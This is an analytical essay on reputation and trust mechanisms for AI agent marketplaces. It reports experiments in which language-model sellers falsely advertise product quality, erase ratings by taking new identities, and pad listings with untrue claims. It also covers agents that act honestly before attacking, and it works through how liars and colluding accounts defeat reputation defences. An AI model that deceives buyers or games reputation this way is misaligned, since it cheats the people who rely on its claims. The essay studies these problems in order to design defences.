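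These systems were vulnerable because buyers preferred an unknown seller to one with a bad record or, in Basic Trunits, because newcomers got a free starting balance of trust. Prost notes that an older system, Sporas, avoids this by starting newcomers at the lowest possible reputation, so nobody can improve a score by changing names.

### Who pays to stop restarts

An entry fee for every new identity can replace the waiting period. In the example, a fee of 5.3 would be enough, because a cheat would have to pay it again in the next round. The market could share the fees among its participants, so honest agents that stay long enough get their money back. But agents that stay only briefly would lose most of their fee, and some agents would stay just to collect payments.

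If the market keeps the fees, they fall hardest on those with little money. Friedman and Resnick describe a population in which rich players care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. A player gains 1 by cheating, so a fee has to be above 100 to deter the rich. A poor player can expect to gain only about 10 from taking part, so they will stay out. A fee that deters a large company's agents could similarly exclude a small developer.

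Friedman and Resnick prefer identities that nobody can replace. A trusted intermediary would give each person at most one permanent identifier for a particular market. People could still use ordinary names, but others would distrust anyone who did, so choosing the permanent identifier amounts to a promise not to restart under a new name. Newcomers with a permanent identifier would face no waiting period or fee.

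A blind signature lets the intermediary sign an identifier without learning who uses it. Friedman and Resnick compare the method to an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant writes a new identifier on a sheet, seals it in the envelope and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this person hasn't applied before, then signs the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the sheet. The applicant can then show the signed identifier to others. The intermediary could still guess the owner if a new identifier appeared right after an application, so the applicant should wait before using it.

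Permanent identities shift the burden to agents with undeserved bad records. In the example, if false accusations destroy Birch's reputation, Birch can start again under a new name and lose 5.4. If it can't replace its identity, it could lose the full 38. Names that are easy to replace therefore limit the damage from slander as well as the punishment for cheating, and a market should make names permanent only if it can correct false reports. It also has to decide how widely each identifier applies. A bad record that follows an agent into every market deters cheating more strongly, but it also lets competitors connect activities that the owner wants to keep separate.

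A deposit is a third option. The agent gets its money back if it behaves well, so an honest agent mainly loses the use of the money while it is held. Unlike an entry fee, a deposit requires somebody to decide when an agent forfeits it, and that decision may be wrong. Some designs make the deposit optional. *Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes that reports from a new identity should carry little weight at first and gain influence over time, unless the agent stakes money or provides stronger verification.

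### Language-model sellers that can restart

Kerr and Cohen programmed their sellers to cheat. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested whether language models would cheat without being told to. Their simulated market, TruthMarketTwin, has ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, and lasts ten rounds. Buyers see a product's advertised quality and the seller's ratings, but learn the true quality only after they pay. New ratings become visible after a delay. The market sets the prices, which produce these results for each unit:

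| What the seller makes | What it advertises | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | High quality | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality | Low quality | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality | High quality | $6 | −$4 |

After a certain round, a seller can also erase its ratings and re-enter the market. Sellers can take only one action per round, so a seller that restarts apparently misses a round of sales.

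In every round, Lei and colleagues asked each seller to choose whether to exploit each of five weaknesses of reputation systems that Kerr and Cohen had described. The answers didn't go into the sellers' memory.

| Weakness | What the seller could choose to do | Share of answers that chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Sell low quality in a final round, after which the market deletes its reputation | 100% |
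| Re-entry | Erase many bad reviews by taking a new identity | 63.4% |
| Initial window | Sell low quality while buyers know nothing about it | 43.4% |
| Value imbalance | Cut prices to build a reputation quickly, perhaps to exploit it later | 23.2% |
| Reputation lag | Cheat before bad ratings become visible | 16.2% |

Lei and colleagues' conclusion that every seller planned to exploit the end of the market is too strong, given how the questions were worded. The sellers were told that their sole objective was to maximise profit, then asked a hypothetical question about a last round. In the re-entry question, they were also told that they had many bad reviews for fraud, whether or not they did. Cutting prices to win customers also isn't dishonest in itself.

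The GPT-4o sellers' actions are better evidence. Together they restarted 10.6 times per run, about once per seller, and falsely advertised 26% of the units they listed as high quality. Their written reasoning discussed deception more in the last three rounds. On eBay, by contrast, Lei and colleagues estimated that negative feedback rose 44% before sellers left. If 1% of a seller's feedback is normally negative, a 44% rise would bring it to only 1.44%, so most sellers who leave evidently don't cheat everyone they can. Some people may stay honest out of conscience or fear of the law, neither of which was in the GPT-4o sellers' instructions.

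The experiment doesn't show how well ratings work when buyers act on them. Buyers had so much money that they bought every unit on offer, so sellers never lost a sale because of a bad rating. A seller would have earned the most by making nine low-quality units every round and advertising them all as high quality, for a profit of $54, compared with $16 from four high-quality units advertised honestly. The sellers didn't know this, because they had read in their instructions that better ratings might attract more buyers. That belief is probably why they cheated less than they profitably could have.

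### A guarantee that still works in the last round

Lei and colleagues also tested a version in which sellers could back a claim about quality with money. For a high-quality claim, the seller stakes $8. A buyer who receives low quality can pay $1 to challenge the claim, and wins the $8 if the challenge succeeds. The seller's profit on a unit is

Π = P − C − δE

where P is the price for the advertised quality, C is the cost of making the true quality, E is the stake, and δ is 1 if a buyer successfully challenges the claim and 0 otherwise. An honest high-quality sale earns 8 − 4 = $4. A false claim earns 8 − 2 = $6 if nobody challenges it, but 8 − 2 − 8 = −$2 if a buyer does. If buyers challenge false claims with probability p, cheating earns 6 − 8p on average, which is less than the honest $4 once p exceeds 1/4.

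This calculation doesn't depend on future sales. The seller puts up the stake before the buyer pays, so it can lose that money even in the last round, and changing its name afterwards doesn't recover it. A bad rating, in contrast, can only reduce the seller's future income.

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Low-quality units sold as high quality | 45.8 | 14.0 |
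| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Fraudulent sales fell from 13% to 3% of the total. Profit from honest sales rose from $959 to $1,541, partly because sellers made more of them and a larger share were high-quality units, which earn $4 instead of $1. Sellers also used about 92% of their production budgets with guarantees and 64% without. Lei and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with human buyers in which guarantees reduced cheating by language-model sellers and raised honest sellers' profits.

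The penalty may not have produced this result. The 14 remaining frauds earned the sellers $84, exactly $6 each, so no seller seems to have lost a stake. Sellers may have left the guarantee off their false listings, or buyers may not have challenged them. Buyers bought everything, with or without a guarantee, so a profit-seeking seller could have ignored the guarantee and kept cheating. The theory works only if buyers refuse high-quality claims without a guarantee. In this experiment, the prospect of a penalty, or just reading rules about honest advertising, seems to have been enough to reduce fraud.

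Three further tests let sellers exchange messages and began with bad news about fees, debts or a price war. With ratings only, frauds averaged 7 to 10 per run, far fewer than the 45.8 in the main comparison. Guarantees reduced them to zero after the news about fees and to one after the news about debts, but only from 9.8 to 8.0 after the news of a price war. Lei and colleagues suggest that guarantees work less well when competition reduces profits. But the price war was only announced, and the market's prices stayed the same. The drop from 9.8 to 8.0 is also small compared with the variation between runs.

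All these results come from five runs per condition with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Newer models may be more honest, or better at noticing that ratings don't hurt them.

The simulation also settled every dispute correctly. In a real market, a dishonest buyer could challenge an honest seller, and with a $1 fee and an $8 prize, the buyer would profit on average if the chance of winning was above 1/8. A judge can easily check whether a translated customs file has three figures missing, but not whether its style is poor. Guarantees therefore protect honest sellers best when the quality of the work is easy to check. They make little sense for one-cent jobs, where judging a dispute would cost more than the job.

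### Buying a good name

An agent can also skip the newcomer's wait by buying an identity that already has a good record. In the worked example, such an identity is worth up to 5.7 to an honest newcomer, because that is the income it would otherwise miss in its first three rounds.

Being able to sell a name can make sellers more honest before they leave. If a departing agent can sell its name for 5.7 in the next round, the sale is worth 5.4 to it today, slightly more than the 5 it would gain by cheating and ruining the name. Friedman and Resnick cite a model by Steven Tadelis in which the chance to sell a name privately keeps sellers honest until they leave. A commentary in the Press Herald makes a similar point about social media. A verified account from 2009 sold for about $900, which the commentary compares to a $900 deposit on every post.

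Selling a good name is dangerous when the buyer is a cheat. A cheat that pays 5.7 for the name and defrauds one customer of 5 loses money, but if it can defraud four customers before ratings appear, it takes 20. The sale then gives the previous owner a last reward for its honesty at the expense of the new owner's customers. Friedman and Resnick also cite an earlier model by Tadelis in which skilled sellers sell their names to less skilled ones, which makes a good name less informative but not worthless.

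Some sellers can build a misleading record without buying an identity. In an earlier version of their eBay study, Cabral and Hortaçsu describe sellers who first collect good feedback as buyers. Ratings from buying and selling went on the same record, although paying promptly for cheap items shows little about how someone will treat customers.

ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard, makes agent identities easy to sell. Each identity is a non-fungible token, the kind people use to trade digital art, and whoever owns the token owns the agent. Feedback is tied to the agent's ID number, so it stays with the token after a sale. The new owner can replace the registration file and direct customers to a different service.

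The live version has one safeguard. According to a guide from RNWY, a transfer erases the agent's payment address, and the new owner has to prove control of another wallet before adding it. CryptoSlate describes the verification as protection against an attacker who redirects payments while keeping the agent's reputation. The verification doesn't warn customers that a previous owner earned the ratings.

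Customers could check the public ledger, which shows every transfer of an identity, and count only the ratings since the last one. The registry's summary in Ethereum's draft can't select ratings by owner, so somebody else would have to build this filter. The filter would also miss private sales, because an owner could hand over the key to its wallet, or sell the company that holds it, without a transfer appearing on the ledger. Prost proposes reputation that owners can't transfer at all, but software can't easily stop someone from sharing a key. The best protection for customers may be that a secret sale is risky for the identity's buyer, because the seller could keep a copy of the key and take the identity back.

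### When the agent behind the name changes

A whitewasher changes its name but keeps its model, code and memory. The buyer of an identity takes over an existing name and may replace everything behind it. Ordinary changes, such as a new model or a rewritten prompt, fall between these extremes and raise the question of how much an agent can change before its old ratings stop applying.

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) defines an agent by its identity, its memory and the code that it runs, and treats the language model as a replaceable part. Under this definition, an agent that moves to a new model with its owner's permission is still the same agent, while a copy is a replica. This helps an owner keep unfinished work going, but a customer can't use the definition to judge whether the agent will translate as well as before.

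Customers use an agent's record to predict what it will do and to hold someone responsible for it. If the agent's model changes, the record becomes a weaker predictor, but the same owner still has the agent's good name to lose. If a new owner takes over and runs the same software, the translations may be just as good for now, but customers no longer know how much the owner values the name.

Upgrading an agent to a better model can still make it less predictable. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) points out that a new model can perform well without preserving the agent's behaviour. It proposes running the old and new models on the same tasks and checking them using the agent's own account, another model's judgement, and a comparison with known correct answers. The agent's own account is probably the least useful to a customer because, like a seller's listing,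 it is a self-description.

An agent can also change without anyone deciding to change it. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes agents that resumed a conversation and gave apparently suitable replies, but identified themselves as the underlying model or software instead of the character their owner had set up. This happened because they had lost the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. If those instructions include "check every figure twice", the agent could stop doing so and still sound normal. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) therefore tested whether agents keep to their assigned identity in ordinary interactions, using scoring that the agents didn't control, and found that some models left out parts of it.

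Erasing an agent's record after every change would punish honest maintenance. In the worked example, an agent that replaced its model once a year would lose three rounds of income each time, so owners would put off useful updates. It is better for a market to keep all the ratings and label each with the agent's owner and software version at the time. A buyer could then give less weight to ratings of an older version while still holding the owner responsible for them.

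Such labels depend on owners reporting their changes. The registration file in Ethereum's draft has no required field for the model or prompt, and an owner that keeps the file on an ordinary website can edit it without leaving a trace on the ledger. Suppose Alder earns its 40 good ratings with an expensive model, then switches to a cheap one that makes more mistakes. Alder has good reason not to report the switch, and customers may learn of it only when their translations contain errors.

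## Discounting doubtful reports and rewarding honest ones

A customer who finds errors in one of Alder's translations can warn other buyers, but Alder's owner can post equally plausible warnings about Birch. Buyers who can't tell which warnings are true can limit the damage by giving doubtful reports less weight. A market can also try to make honesty profitable by paying witnesses for truthful reports or taking business away from dishonest sellers. Most of these methods are more than twenty years old, and researchers have recently tried related designs with language-model agents.

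### The beta reputation score

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, count an agent's good dealings, r, and its bad ones, s, and turn them into a score:

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The score is the expected probability that an agent's next dealing will go well, assuming all probabilities from 0 to 1 were equally likely at the start. An agent with no record scores 0.5.

Suppose a buyer has had three good dealings with Birch and one bad one, which gives Birch a score of 4/6, or 0.67. Alder's owner then posts ten false accusations. At full weight, they cut the score to 4/16, or 0.25. If the buyer counts each accusation as a tenth of a bad dealing, the score falls to 4/7, or 0.57, and the buyer may well stay with Birch.

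The discount weakens true warnings just as much. If the ten accusations come from real customers, 0.25 is the right score, and a buyer who sees 0.57 may hire a careless service. When each complaint carries a tenth of the weight, it would take 100 true ones to bring the score down to 0.25. An attacker also needs 100 complaints, but it can write the extra ones itself, which raises its bill from 2.7 cents to 27 cents at the price of a rating on Base.

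Discounting also shrinks the reward for honesty. For example, a buyer may be comparing two services it has never used, one with ten true good reports and one with ten true bad ones. With the reports at full weight, the services score 0.92 and 0.08. At a tenth of that weight, they score 0.67 and 0.33, so the honest service's lead drops from 0.83 to 0.33.

### Weighing witnesses by their record

A discount does less harm if it falls mainly on liars. Jøsang and Ismail therefore weight each report by the reputation of the agent that makes it. Under their rule, a single report from a witness with r good and s bad dealings on record has a weight of

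2r / (2r + 3s + 6)

The weight is 0 for a witness with no record, 0.29 after three good and three bad dealings, 0.63 after five good ones, and almost 1 after a thousand. Ten new accounts are useless to Alder's owner, even if they praise one another first, because praise from an account with no weight adds nothing. But if every agent in a market starts without a record, no report will ever count, so somebody has to pick a few trusted witnesses at the start, as in EigenTrust.

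The rule also treats a good trading partner as a good witness, but an excellent translation service may still lie about its competitors. Jøsang and Ismail themselves describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by rating each other favourably and making some honest sales. The buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through, but a system that weighted reports by reputation would have given more weight to reports from those two accounts.

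A buyer could instead weight witnesses by how often their earlier reports proved right, using the beta formula with accurate and inaccurate reports in place of good and bad dealings. A patient liar can beat this too. Suppose Alder's owner buys 98 one-cent services through one account and reports truthfully on each. This costs 98 cents and raises the account's weight to 99/100. The account then accuses Birch of losing a file, just as a customer is choosing a service for a $500 job. If the customer later discovers the lie, the account's weight falls only to 99/101, or 0.98, and the account can lie again. Counting reports in proportion to the value of the job, which Jøsang and Ismail suggest for ratings in general, would make this preparation much more expensive.

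Their system can also gradually forget old reports by multiplying all earlier counts by a factor λ whenever a new report arrives. After 25 good dealings followed by 25 bad ones, an agent scores 0.5 without forgetting but only 0.14 with λ = 0.9, so an agent that turns bad soon loses its good reputation. But forgetting also makes a burst of slander more damaging. With 300 good reports and no forgetting, Birch would still score 0.96 after ten false accusations. With λ = 0.9, the 300 good reports count as only ten, and the same accusations cut Birch's score from 0.92 to 0.37.

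### Rejecting reports that contradict experience

A buyer that has dealt with Birch can check others' reports about Birch against its own record. *A Robust Reputation System for P2P and Mobile Ad-hoc Networks* (Buchegger and Le Boudec, 2004) describes a system that keeps two ratings of each participant, one for its conduct and one for its honesty as a witness. The system's deviation test rejects a report that differs too much from what the listener already believes.

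Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, adapted the test to language-model agents. The listener and the witness each have a beta score m, with a variance v = m(1 − m)/(r + s + 3) that shrinks as evidence accumulates. The listener rejects the report if

|m₁ − m₂| / √(v₁ + v₂) ≥ δ

where δ is a tolerance that the designer chooses. With δ = 2, the test gives these results for three reports about Birch:

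| Buyer's own dealings with Birch | What the witness claims | Deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 good, 2 bad | 10 bad | 4.7 | Rejected |
| 8 good, 2 bad | 5 good, 5 bad | 1.4 | Accepted |
| None | 10 bad | 1.4 | Accepted |

The test stops a crude lie when the buyer knows Birch well, but a buyer with no experience of Birch accepts the same lie because it has nothing to compare the report with. Buyers in the x402 market often lack such experience, so the test would protect them least when they most depend on reports.

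Moderate lies get through even when the buyer has experience. Suppose five colluders each claim to have had five good and five bad dealings with Birch, and the buyer adds their counts to its own at a fifth of the weight. The buyer rejects none of the reports, and Birch's score falls from 0.75 to 0.63.

Li and colleagues also accept a report that fails the test if the listener already trusts the witness. A liar can therefore tell the truth until it is trusted, and then have even an extreme accusation accepted. As printed, the rule also raises the threshold for trusting a witness when tests fail. This is presumably a slip, so the rule's direction is worth checking before reuse.

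Mundinger and Le Boudec (2006), in *Analysis of a Reputation System for Mobile Ad-Hoc Networks with Liars*, found in a mathematical model of a deviation test that liars have no effect until their number crosses a sharp threshold. This is reassuring if each witness is a separate person or company, but an owner who can open accounts for a fraction of a cent can buy enough of them to cross the threshold.

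### Attack tests with language-model agents

Li and colleagues tested their system, RAPS, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, with some agents instructed to give misleading reasoning. Agents running on the same model pass messages to one another and then settle on an answer. Each agent has a watchdog, a model that judges whether the messages the agent receives are useful and correct. The agent may also request other agents' assessments of the sender, and it gives the reports it accepts reduced weight when it merges them.

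| Truthful agents | Adversarial agents | Correct answers with reputation | Correct answers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 88.2% | 86.9% |
| 4 | 1 | 87.6% | 83.7% |
| 3 | 2 | 84.3% | 69.3% |
| 2 | 3 | 83.0% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 5 | 86.3% | 53.6% |

Reputation made a large difference when most agents were adversarial. But a single agent reasoning step by step also scored 83.0%, so with three adversaries out of five, the system did about as well as an agent that ignored everyone else. The adversaries attacked the questions, not one another's reputations. A watchdog can check an argument about a question for itself, but it can't check a rumor that Birch lost somebody's file last week.

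In *DRF*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a filter based on agents' ratings of each other's solutions. It gives more weight to raters with better reputations, then picks reputable, cheap agents for later tasks. In teams of 6, 12 and 18 agents, it solved 84.3%, 86.5% and 92.9% of the programming problems, compared with 80.2%, 83.1% and 88.3% for the next-best system. Some agents gave poor or deliberately wrong answers, but the test included no lying raters, since every agent rated the others under the same prompt asking for strict evaluation.

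Attackers would probably do well against the reputation system proposed by Lou and colleagues. A rater's weight is proportional to e raised to the power of its reputation, which runs from 0 to 1, so the most trusted rater counts at most 2.7 times as much as the least trusted. Three accounts with a reputation of 0 would therefore outvote one with a reputation of 1. The system also exempts agents with a reputation above 0.9 from further checks. With the default settings, an agent that starts at 0.5 and gets perfect scores would pass 0.9 after 16 rounds. Lou and colleagues intend agents to lose more reputation for lower scores, but their formula multiplies the loss by the score, so an agent whose work scores zero loses nothing.

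Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, deal with another problem, that several agents may run on the same model and share its errors. In their system ten agents answer the same question, and the system combines the answers of seven. It caps the influence of agents built on one model. If m of them have equal weight, together they count for at most

1 + 0.15(√m − 1)

times as much as one. Three such agents count as 1.11 and a hundred as 2.35. A small language model also judges each answer before the system combines them, so an agent with an excellent record can't easily push through a bad answer.

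That check matters most against agents that behave honestly at first and attack later. In one test, three of the ten agents, running on some of the strongest models, behaved honestly for 30 programming tasks and then attacked on the remaining 70. With a simple majority vote, the group solved 45% of the tasks, down from 83% without an attack. It solved 75% with Beta reputation and 81% with MiniRep.

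The advantage was less consistent elsewhere. Averaged over all attacks, MiniRep solved 61.95% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 54.37% for beta reputation, the next best method. But MiniRep also led the best alternative by 7.5 percentage points when nobody attacked, so much of its lead probably comes from choosing better answers in general. Across all attacks on programming tasks, it was only 0.23 points ahead of EigenTrust. It trailed beta reputation slightly on one of two measures in an emotion-labelling task.

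A cap on shared models makes sense for mathematics, where ten copies of a model may repeat one mistake, but it suits testimony less well. If 60 customers of Birch use agents built on the same model, MiniRep's cap would count their reports as about two, even though the customers ordered 60 separate jobs. The system also has to know which model each agent runs on. Zhang and colleagues consider this reasonable in a managed marketplace, where a registry can record it, but in an open registry an attacker could claim a different model for each of its accounts.

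### Paying witnesses to tell the truth

If nobody can check a report, a market can still compare it with someone else's. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) use this idea, which they call peer prediction, to make telling the truth profitable. A witness reports only what it experienced. The system uses that report to calculate how likely a second witness is to report a bad result, then pays the first witness according to how accurate that prediction proves.

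Suppose Birch is new, and everyone thinks it equally likely to be careful or careless. A careless service returns a bad file 80% of the time and a careful one 20% of the time. A customer that gets a bad file should then be 80% confident that Birch is careless. The chance that the next customer also gets a bad file is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the first customer gets a good file instead, the chance that the next one gets a bad file is 0.32.

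The system pays the first customer 1 − (x − q)² dollars. Here q is the prediction that its report implies, 0.68 for "bad" and 0.32 for "good", and x is 1 if the second customer reports a bad file and 0 if it reports a good one. If the first customer got a bad file and the second is honest, its expected payments are:

| First customer's report | If the second reports "bad" (68%) | If the second reports "good" (32%) | Expected payment |
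|---|---|---|---|
| "Bad" (the truth) | 90 cents | 54 cents | 78 cents |
| "Good" (a lie) | 54 cents | 90 cents | 65 cents |

A witness who lies loses 13 cents, and by symmetry loses the same amount after a good file. Each witness does best by telling the truth if the other does, so honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone.

Paying witnesses whenever they agree would be simpler and would work in this example, but it fails for a service with a good reputation. In the earlier figures for Birch, the chance that it is careless is only 10%, and customers complain 60% of the time about a careless service and 20% about a careful one. A customer that receives a bad file still expects the next customer to be satisfied with a probability of 70%, so it would earn more by hiding the problem. Under peer prediction, an honest report still earns more, but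 only by 0.6 cents per dollar. A one-cent bribe would outweigh that unless the market raised the payments a great deal.

Miller and colleagues note that a market can scale the payments, for instance to cover the effort of a careful review. Somebody has to fund them, though. In an earlier paper, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) balance the budget by charging each payment to a participant other than the one whose report the witness must predict. Otherwise that participant could lower its own bill by changing its report.

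The greater danger is that honesty is only one of several equilibria. If two witnesses agree always to report "bad", each prediction of 0.68 is scored against an x of 1, and each witness receives 90 cents, 12 cents more than for telling the truth. Neither gains by breaking the agreement. If Alder's owner controls both accounts, the market would pay the owner extra for slandering Birch.

Liars can also cause otherwise honest witnesses to lie, if those witnesses report whatever pays them most. Suppose the system picks the second witness at random, and a share of all witnesses always reports "bad" about Birch. Once that share passes about 26%, a customer that received a good file expects the second witness to report "bad" more often than not, so it earns more by reporting "bad" too.

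### Penalising sellers without knowing the truth

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents respond to payments and penalties. They studied sellers that lie about their own products, which the standing check allows. Their language-model merchants wrote listings for products from real catalogues, under pressure to match or beat their rivals. Instructions to be honest didn't help much, and 63% to 80% of the claims the merchants added were still untrue.

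The platform in this study can't check the claims. It sees only complaints, including some from satisfied buyers who complain by mistake. In each round, it lowers a seller's reputation by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where D is the seller's complaint rate, τ is a rate of complaints that the platform forgives, r is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. In the experiments τ was about 7.5%, a little above the rate of mistaken complaints. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers check a trusted seller's claims less closely and so complain less about its lies. To compensate, they set λ to about 3.6, which makes the penalty for the same excess of complaints 4.6 times as large at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

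Forgiving some complaints protected honest sellers, which kept 100% of their sales under Yang and colleagues' rule. They kept 89% under the same rule without forgiveness, 96% under beta reputation, and 91% under a strong penalty without forgiveness.

The penalty alone hardly changed how much the merchants lied. They lied less only when a program also added a note to their input after a fall in reputation. The note said that reputation and sales had dropped after a change to the listing, and told the merchant not to repeat the change. With the penalty and a lasting version of the note, the share of untrue claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for two others. A neutral note added at the same times had no effect.

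The experiment doesn't establish Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the merchants became honest out of self-interest instead of obedience. Although the note never mentions honesty, it tells the merchant what to do, so a merchant that only follows instructions would behave the same way. In an open market, the seller's owner controls what its agent reads, and an owner who profits from lies has no reason to install the note. The platform could still protect buyers by sending less business to sellers with bad reputations, whether or not those sellers reform.

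A clever seller can also lie just enough to stay below the forgiven rate. When Yang and colleagues told language-model merchants to try this, between 47% and 77% of the merchants' added claims were untrue, and their reputations collapsed. A perfectly calculating seller would escape the penalty, but it could mislead only 2.3% of buyers under the basic settings. That rises to 8.8% if only 30% of misled buyers complain, and to 12.5% if 20% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake. The rule stops working when misled buyers complain hardly more often than satisfied ones.

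Deliberate false accusations are a worse threat, but the study doesn't cover them, because its false complaints are honest mistakes. Suppose Birch has 100 customers and five of them complain by mistake. Three fake complaints would raise its complaint rate to about 8% and trigger the penalty. Because the rule is harshest on sellers with the best reputations, Birch would lose more from those three complaints than a mediocre competitor would.

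### What the defences take for granted

| Defence | Needs independent witnesses | Needs lasting identities | Needs agents that respond to payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same discount for every stranger's report | Yes, or the liar just sends more | No | No |
| Weighting by a witness's record | Yes, or colluders vouch for each other | Yes, for witnesses | No |
| Deviation test | Yes, above a threshold of liars | Yes, for the agent under review | No |
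| Cap on agents with the same model | Yes, across different models | Yes | No |
| Peer prediction | Yes | No, if the market pays at once | Yes, for witnesses |
| Penalty for excess complaints | Yes, among complainants | Yes, for sellers | Yes, if it is to reform sellers |

Every method in the table depends on independent witnesses, which are hardest to find in open agent markets. On Base, 91% of reviewers shared a source of funds with another reviewer, so a buyer can't assume that ten accounts represent ten independent witnesses. A max-flow score could help because all the accounts behind one link have to share it, but it would put honest newcomers at some disadvantage.

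Lasting identities are just as scarce in a market where a new name costs less than a cent. Weighting reports by the witness's record still helps somewhat there, because a witness that returns under a new name starts with no weight and has to build it up again.

Whether agents respond to payoffs depends on the model, as in Zhu and colleagues' donation games. Owners care about money, so a stake that the owner loses when the agent makes a false claim may deter such claims even if the agent ignores incentives. This only works if someone can judge whether the claim was false.

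A marketplace that verifies its customers comes closer to meeting these conditions. It can draw the second witness for peer prediction at random from customers who hired Birch. If Alder's owner controls 5% of these customers, the owner's accounts are rarely paired with each other, and reporting "bad" after a good file loses about 10 cents in expected payments instead of earning a bonus. That loss might deter a customer with a grudge, but it would hardly deter a rival competing for a $500 job.
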